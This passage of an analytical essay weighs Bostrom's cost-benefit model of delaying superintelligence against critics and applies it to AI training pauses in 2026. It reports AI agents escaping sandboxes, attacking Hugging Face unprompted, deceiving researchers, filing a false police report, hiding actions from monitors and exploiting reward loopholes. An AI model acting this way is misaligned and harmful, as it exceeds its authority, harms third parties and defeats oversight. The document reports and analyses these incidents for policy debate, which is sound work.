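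But we could give future people some weight without letting them outweigh everyone else, as Mogensen suggested when discussing the generations closest to us. Even a little weight changes the timing a lot. Another commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the optimal wait in Bostrom's basic model is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to accept 1,008 years instead could wait about 11 years, which would reduce the chance that the launch ends human history from about 19% to 6%.

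In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom says that the statement in Bostrom's paper that it considers only existing people is a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom recommend recklessness and then say he was only exploring one point of view. The paper does say that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. But it also states without qualification that risky surgery is the right comparison for superintelligence, and a reader could easily forget that this holds only if we leave out everyone who might be born later. Bostrom softened one claim in the LessWrong version, which says it is "plausible" that an early launch would raise our life expectancy, while the working paper says this is "clear".

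### What people want besides longer lives

Someone who counts only people now alive may still deny that those people's interests consist only of years of good life. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, points out that people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and to live in a world they understand. Extinction would defeat a mother's hope that her family will continue for centuries, even if her unborn descendants don't count in their own right.

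Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes. He thinks that parents' concern for their children favours a later launch, while children's concern for their parents favours an earlier one. He suggests that AI might help people understand the world better. He leaves the wish that humanity should survive to a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he says he may never write.

Leaving out the wish for humanity to continue is a serious omission, because that wish doesn't cancel out as concern for parents and children might. If many living people have it, even a strictly person-affecting calculation has to include it. Its effect on the result is hard to estimate, because nobody in this exchange has measured how many years of their own lives people would give up to satisfy it. Haggstrom is confident that the average person would think it mad to accept even a 1% chance of an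 AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, but he offers no survey. People may also answer such questions differently when they or their parents are dying.

### Fates worse than death

In the model, a launch leads to either everyone dying or everyone flourishing. A commenter called cousin_it thinks this leaves out a third outcome, in which people survive but live in permanent servitude. This might happen if a superintelligence obeyed a few powerful people. Others replied that rulers would have no economic reason to enslave anyone once machines could do every job better. He answered that people have often wanted to dominate others for its own sake.

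We can account for the possibility of a terrible future by giving a terrible life negative value. Suppose a launch has a 60% chance of killing everyone, a 30% chance of giving everyone 1,400 good years, and a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years that are as bad as the good ones are good. The expected value is 280 good years, still far more than 40. If good and terrible futures each had a 20% chance, they would cancel out, and never launching would be better. Terrible futures would count for even more if the worst suffering is worse than the greatest happiness is good.

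Safety work that prevents an AI from killing people might still leave it under a tyrant's control, so delaying launch to do that work could reduce the risk of death without reducing the risk of servitude. People who fear servitude more than death should therefore ask which risk a delay would reduce, and they can't learn that from the single figure for launch risk.

### Other ways to live longer

Several critics ask why people should risk everything on superintelligence if ordinary medicine might also defeat ageing. Bostrom agrees that such medicine would change how much delay is worthwhile. If we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, we could wait 50 years for safer AI while facing about the same risk of death as in ten years of waiting now.

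He also models a case where the yearly death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI becomes available. In one of his scenarios with an initial risk of 80%, this lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18 at a time preference of 3%, and to about 34 years at 1.5%. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, though he models the pace of safety work in great detail. The complaint is justified, because the harm from waiting depends on how many people would die before they could benefit, and more gradual medical progress that doesn't need superintelligence would also reduce that harm.

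Another suggestion is cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If everyone who died while waiting had a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch, the best wait in the basic model with 10% safety progress and an initial risk of 50% would rise from 9.4 years to about 17.

Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but notes that hardly anyone uses them. He sees more hope in medicine that slows ageing, because more people would want it, though progress has been slow. Either approach would help most if it reached the people likely to die soonest. Saving a few rich enthusiasts would barely reduce the harm delay does to everyone else.

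### Who has consented?

A patient with heart disease can decide for herself whether to have a dangerous operation, and only she risks dying from it. With superintelligence, one company or government could make the decision, and everyone would face the risk. The comparison with surgery also makes the choice seem more urgent than it is for most people. Bostrom's patient has several months to live without the operation, while the average person in his model has 40 years.

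Haggstrom thinks nobody should build superintelligence without people's informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that the paper doesn't mention consent.

Bostrom partly answered this in his reply to Kulveit. A surgeon can explain which operation offers the best prospects and still leave the decision to the patient. In the same way, we can study how the date of a launch would affect people without saying who should choose it. Bostrom also expects that the real decision will not come from the fairest or most legitimate process. This defends the analysis but does not answer Haggstrom's objection to an actual launch, because a surgeon who operates against a patient's will wrongs her even if he is right about her life expectancy.

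Another commenter uses a lottery to illustrate the problem. Someone could kill 97% of humanity, chosen at random, so that the other 3% would live for 1,400 years. Everyone's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The simple model treats this as equal to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everybody, yet almost nobody would think the lottery acceptable. The commenter adds that the launch seems even worse, because the lottery would leave survivors who could have children.

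Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. His later models also consider other things, such as caution. He also suggested that actively killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. But on Foot's account, a company whose superintelligence kills people has done harm, not merely allowed it.

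A majority vote would only partly solve the problem. If 60% of people voted to accept a 20% risk of death, more than 3 billion others would face it against their will, many of them young people with little to gain from hurrying. If the majority voted to wait, people already dying would lose a chance of survival that they wanted to take. The complaints of these two groups deserve equal weight unless doing harm needs more justification than allowing it, in which case the complaint of those who refuse the risk counts for more.

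## What do these arguments imply for pausing or releasing an AI system?

Nobody in 2026 was choosing a launch date for superintelligence. Companies and governments were making smaller decisions, such as whether to stop training a model for two weeks or hold back a release for two months. To apply the earlier arguments to a decision like this, we can ask:

- What exactly would stop? A company can pause training, stop its own staff from using a model, postpone a general release, or withhold one dangerous capability.
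- Who would lose by waiting, and how much?
- What would people learn or repair in the meantime?
- What harm could nobody undo if the work went ahead?
- Would others carry on?

Postponing a release does not protect anyone from a model that does harm before its release, so it matters what a pause stops. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

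### What would a two-week pause cost?

Suppose AI will one day cure all disease, and a two-week pause moves that day back by two weeks. If the cure would have prevented all of the 170,000 daily deaths Bostrom cites, about 2.4 million people, or 0.03% of a population of 8 billion, would die because of the delay. On average, the pause would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of everyone dying by about 0.03 percentage points.

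A two-week delay to the cure would lead to at most 2.4 million deaths, and probably far fewer. Some of the 170,000 people who die each day die in accidents or wars, and a new treatment would take years to reach everyone. One company's pause delays the cure by the full two weeks only if no other company would have produced it first and nothing else was holding it up. The launch might also fail. If it has an even chance of killing everyone, an earlier launch would have saved, on average, only half of those who died waiting. The death toll could exceed 2.4 million only if a two-week pause delayed the cure by more than two weeks, for example because important researchers left.

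Counting deaths also treats a catastrophe and a delay as equally bad for each person who dies. This is reasonable if both would deprive each person of 1,400 years of life. But suppose AI cures diseases without stopping ageing, so that each patient it saves lives ten more years, while a catastrophe would take 40 years from the average person. The cut in risk needed to justify the pause is then less than 0.01 percentage points. For someone who counts all future generations and puts the background risk of extinction at 0.1% a year, it is only about 0.004 points.

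No safety test could tell a 10% chance of catastrophe from a 9.97% chance, so it is more useful to ask how quickly safety work would have to reduce the risk. If the risk is 10%, a two-week pause would cut it by 0.03 percentage points if researchers were removing about 7.5% of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is only 1%, they would have to remove about 55% of it each year to achieve the same cut. Even then, we couldn't be sure that the pause made people safer overall, because a less careful company might use the time to get ahead.

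### What did companies hold back in 2026?

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training of GPT-6 Astra | Just over two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Scrapped, with a successor nearly two months later |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | About a month |
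| Anthropic, autumn | Early training of a new base model | More than a month |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. In September another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training again. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet.

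OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. It also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so some of the benefit went to people outside OpenAI. It learned all this by running AI agents, and would have learned less if it had stopped using AI altogether.

It is harder to say whether 11 days were enough. OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate the safety of AI systems, had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

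The case for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra seems strong. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) says that the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks in internal tests. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so they only went without the improvement until GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. If an agent had sent a customer's private files to strangers, OpenAI couldn't have got them back by withdrawing the model.

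We know less about whether OpenAI solved the problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. This doesn't show the model stays within its authority when it works alone.

Anthropic paused some of its training after its agents broke into other people's systems. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reports that outside testing restarted after about a month, with stricter safeguards. The company kept reviewing its models' actions and found that one agent had sent Philadelphia police a false murder report. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that the company traced such behaviour partly to flawed training environments, which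 may have taught models that finding loopholes would earn a reward. More training in those environments could have made the fault worse, so even a short pause was useful if Anthropic repaired them.

Anthropic delayed the new base model for a different reason. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, it wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The company can never recall stolen weights, so waiting has option value.

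None of these companies was withholding a finished cure. The immediate losses fell on customers and investors, and patients lost out only if the work would eventually have led to better medicine.

Governments also delayed models in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. A government that delays a model blocks a company's help rather than withholding its own, and on some views blocking help is harder to justify.

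### How much time does each side want?

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows the harm delay can do. But he thinks that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By the same rough method as before, a year's delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, or 0.8% of people now alive. If the risk of everyone dying is 10%, researchers would have to lower it to about 9.2% during that year to offset that many deaths. If the risk is below 0.8% to begin with, even eliminating it would not offset them.

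Anthropic's first specific commitment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for research on future ones, is much smaller. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that the capabilities he fears are six generations of Claude away, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks, and Anthropic can keep using its older models during each one. The company describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step, so it may later wait longer.

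Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to slow down, but Häggström wants to stop. Stopping is right if the driver can wait safely for the fog to clear. If a passenger is seriously ill, as Bostrom's comparison with heart disease suggests, the right choice depends on how long the fog will last and how near the edge is.

According to Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they aren't asking anyone to stop or slow down yet. People who disagree about how long to wait can all support the effort, because it would make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to one.

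In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, although Bostrom thinks they would like people to build superintelligence after a very long delay.

They could value time exactly as Bostrom does and still reach this conclusion, because they think a launch would almost certainly kill everyone. If the chance of that is 99%, launching two weeks earlier would save, on average, at most 24,000 of the 2.4 million people who would die waiting. They disagree with Bostrom mainly about the size of the risk and how quickly safety work can reduce it.

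President Trump values time for a different reason. He rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On this view, losing a month is bad because a rival might use it, so there is no reason to object if everyone slows down equally. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to his own company's decision to delay a model. Meta's delay shows that a company can sometimes wait without an agreement, but not that every company will wait when it should.

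### How can a pause go wrong?

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause:

- A company that is ahead can spend some of its lead on safety. This needs no new law and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks that any lead today amounts to only a few months.
- A government can impose a moratorium. It can last longer, but officials may keep it in place after it has stopped being useful, or exempt military projects.
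- Several governments can agree on a prohibition. Inspections could make it harder to move the work abroad, but if the ban proved to be a mistake, there would be no country where development could continue.

He also lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Developers might work in secret or move to less careful countries. Advocates of a treaty can reply that these risks are a reason to include more countries and inspect them. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could catch a company breaking its promises, but they couldn't find a secret laboratory in a country that refused to admit them.

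A pause could also be followed by a sudden jump in AI capabilities if hardware and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. If the available computing power doubles every year, companies could train a model with eight times as much of it as soon as a three-year pause ends. Society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would largely avoid this by restricting both computing infrastructure and research. But enforcing such a broad ban would require much more surveillance, and Bostrom fears that the authorities who enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

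Another fear is that a temporary pause will become permanent. OpenAI's training pauses ended within weeks, but the company had strong commercial reasons to restart. Officials running a moratorium might have no such reasons, so an automatic end date matters more.

Bostrom also worries that warnings will lose credibility if people ignore them and no disaster follows. We have some evidence about this from 2023, when an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. AI ethicists such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter neglected the harm AI was already doing, and people who warned of extinction gradually came to be called "doomers", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But three years later, Amodei and over a thousand employees of AI companies called for a slower pace or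 the means to achieve one, so the earlier warnings didn't prevent later ones, although they may have made some people harder to persuade.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, and he accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign could do good, for example by attracting money for safety research. His list is a good guide to designing a pause, but it can't show that pausing is worse than carrying on, because carrying on can also go wrong in many ways.

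### Is it useless to stop if a rival carries on?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that progress may have to slow down, but that this is too risky for any company to do alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stopped.

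This reasoning has already affected policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Mills and Sabin report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that it still paused some training that summer.

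A pause can be counterproductive if it helps a less careful rival. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of building a powerful system before its rival does. Its system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and the rival's would carry 20%, so the overall risk is 14%. A pause would reduce the risk from the careful company's system to 8%, but would also help the rival catch up. If the careful company's chance of being first fell to 55%, the overall risk would fall to 13.4%. If it fell to 40%, the overall risk would rise to 15.2%. The pause reduces the overall risk only if that chance stays above 50%.

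So a short pause may be worthwhile even if a longer one isn't. Relying on this argument is also a problem because each company may believe it is the careful one. If both race for this reason, at least one of them is wrong, and its mistake makes everyone less safe.

The example assumes that only the first system is dangerous. If each company's system is a separate danger, it is more useful for one company to slow down by itself. Two systems with independent 10% risks have a combined risk of 19%. If one company halves its risk and the other does nothing, the total falls to 14.5%. OpenAI's repairs in September made its own agents less likely to attack anyone, whatever Anthropic was doing. And if a company's system killed people, saying that a rival's system would have killed them anyway would be a poor excuse.

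Rivals may also follow a company that slows down. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators on the same day that Amodei did. Anthropic paused training soon after OpenAI did, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. But both companies were dealing with their own security failures, so their pauses are weak evidence that either would match a year-long pause. Anthropic has warned investors that pausing training could delay its revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

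Countries face the same problem. Amodei fears that authoritarian states will get ahead, so he wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. If China is far behind, as Alberto believes, American companies can slow down for a while without losing their lead. But an agreement is harder to reach if China thinks the purpose is to keep it in second place. According to Alberto, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

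Also, being first is valuable only if the winner can control what it builds. If an American system and a Chinese one would be equally likely to escape human control, which country finishes first doesn't affect that risk. The argument for racing is strongest for someone who thinks controlling the system will be fairly easy and the rival would use it badly.

### Is a pause worth more early or late?

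Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have done little with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He likens using them to study the dangers of advanced AI to experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology. He says researchers learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong.

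In Bostrom's examples, the yearly rate of safety progress jumps from 5% to 70% once a working system exists. Two weeks of safety work would remove about 0.2% of the risk if done before that point and 4.5% if done just after it. If the risk is 10%, the early pause cuts it by 0.02 percentage points, which is not quite enough to make up for 2.4 million deaths. The later pause cuts it by 0.45 points, 15 times the reduction needed.

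These rates are guesses, and they leave out some reasons to act early. The attack on Hugging Face happened before any release, so a system could do serious harm before it is finished. If AI increasingly builds its own successors, as Amodei believes it is starting to, the best time to pause may also be very short, and people may not recognise it until it is over.

If a company is three months ahead of its competitors and pauses for that long over a model that turns out to be harmless, it will have no lead left when it builds a dangerous one. This is a reason to save long pauses for models that show signs of danger. Preparing for a pause doesn't use up the lead, because governments can work out how to inspect data centres, and companies can decide which test results would make them stop, while training continues. If they leave this until a dangerous system exists, they may spend the most valuable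 weeks of the pause arguing about how to enforce it.
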